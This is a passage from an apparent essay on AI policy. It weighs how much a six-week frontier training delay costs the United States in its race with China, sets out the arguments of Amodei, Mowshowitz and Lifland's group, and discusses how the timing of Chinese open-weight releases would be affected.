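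According to Parekh, Amodei puts the American lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months. If each day of delay shortened that lead by a day, a six-week delay would use up 12% to 23% of it, and a 90-day delay a quarter to a half. But the AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. If that is right, the United States loses very little of its lead in those capabilities. Anthropic might still lose customers, because its new product will go on sale six weeks later.

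Critics therefore can't easily argue both that such a delay is too weak to slow dangerous AI and that it lets competitors win the race. Longer waits do create a conflict because they postpone dangerous capabilities by months.

In reply to the objection, Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to slow China, such as tighter export controls on chips, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Lifland's group accepts that competition limits what one country can do, but thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, much longer than any American lead. It therefore argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the negotiations failed, it would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without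 losing.

American rules also would not have made Z.AI or Moonshot wait before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. They might still affect such releases indirectly. If American developers released their models a month later and Moonshot kept to its policy of staying behind closed models that have been public for three months, its open models would have to wait as well.
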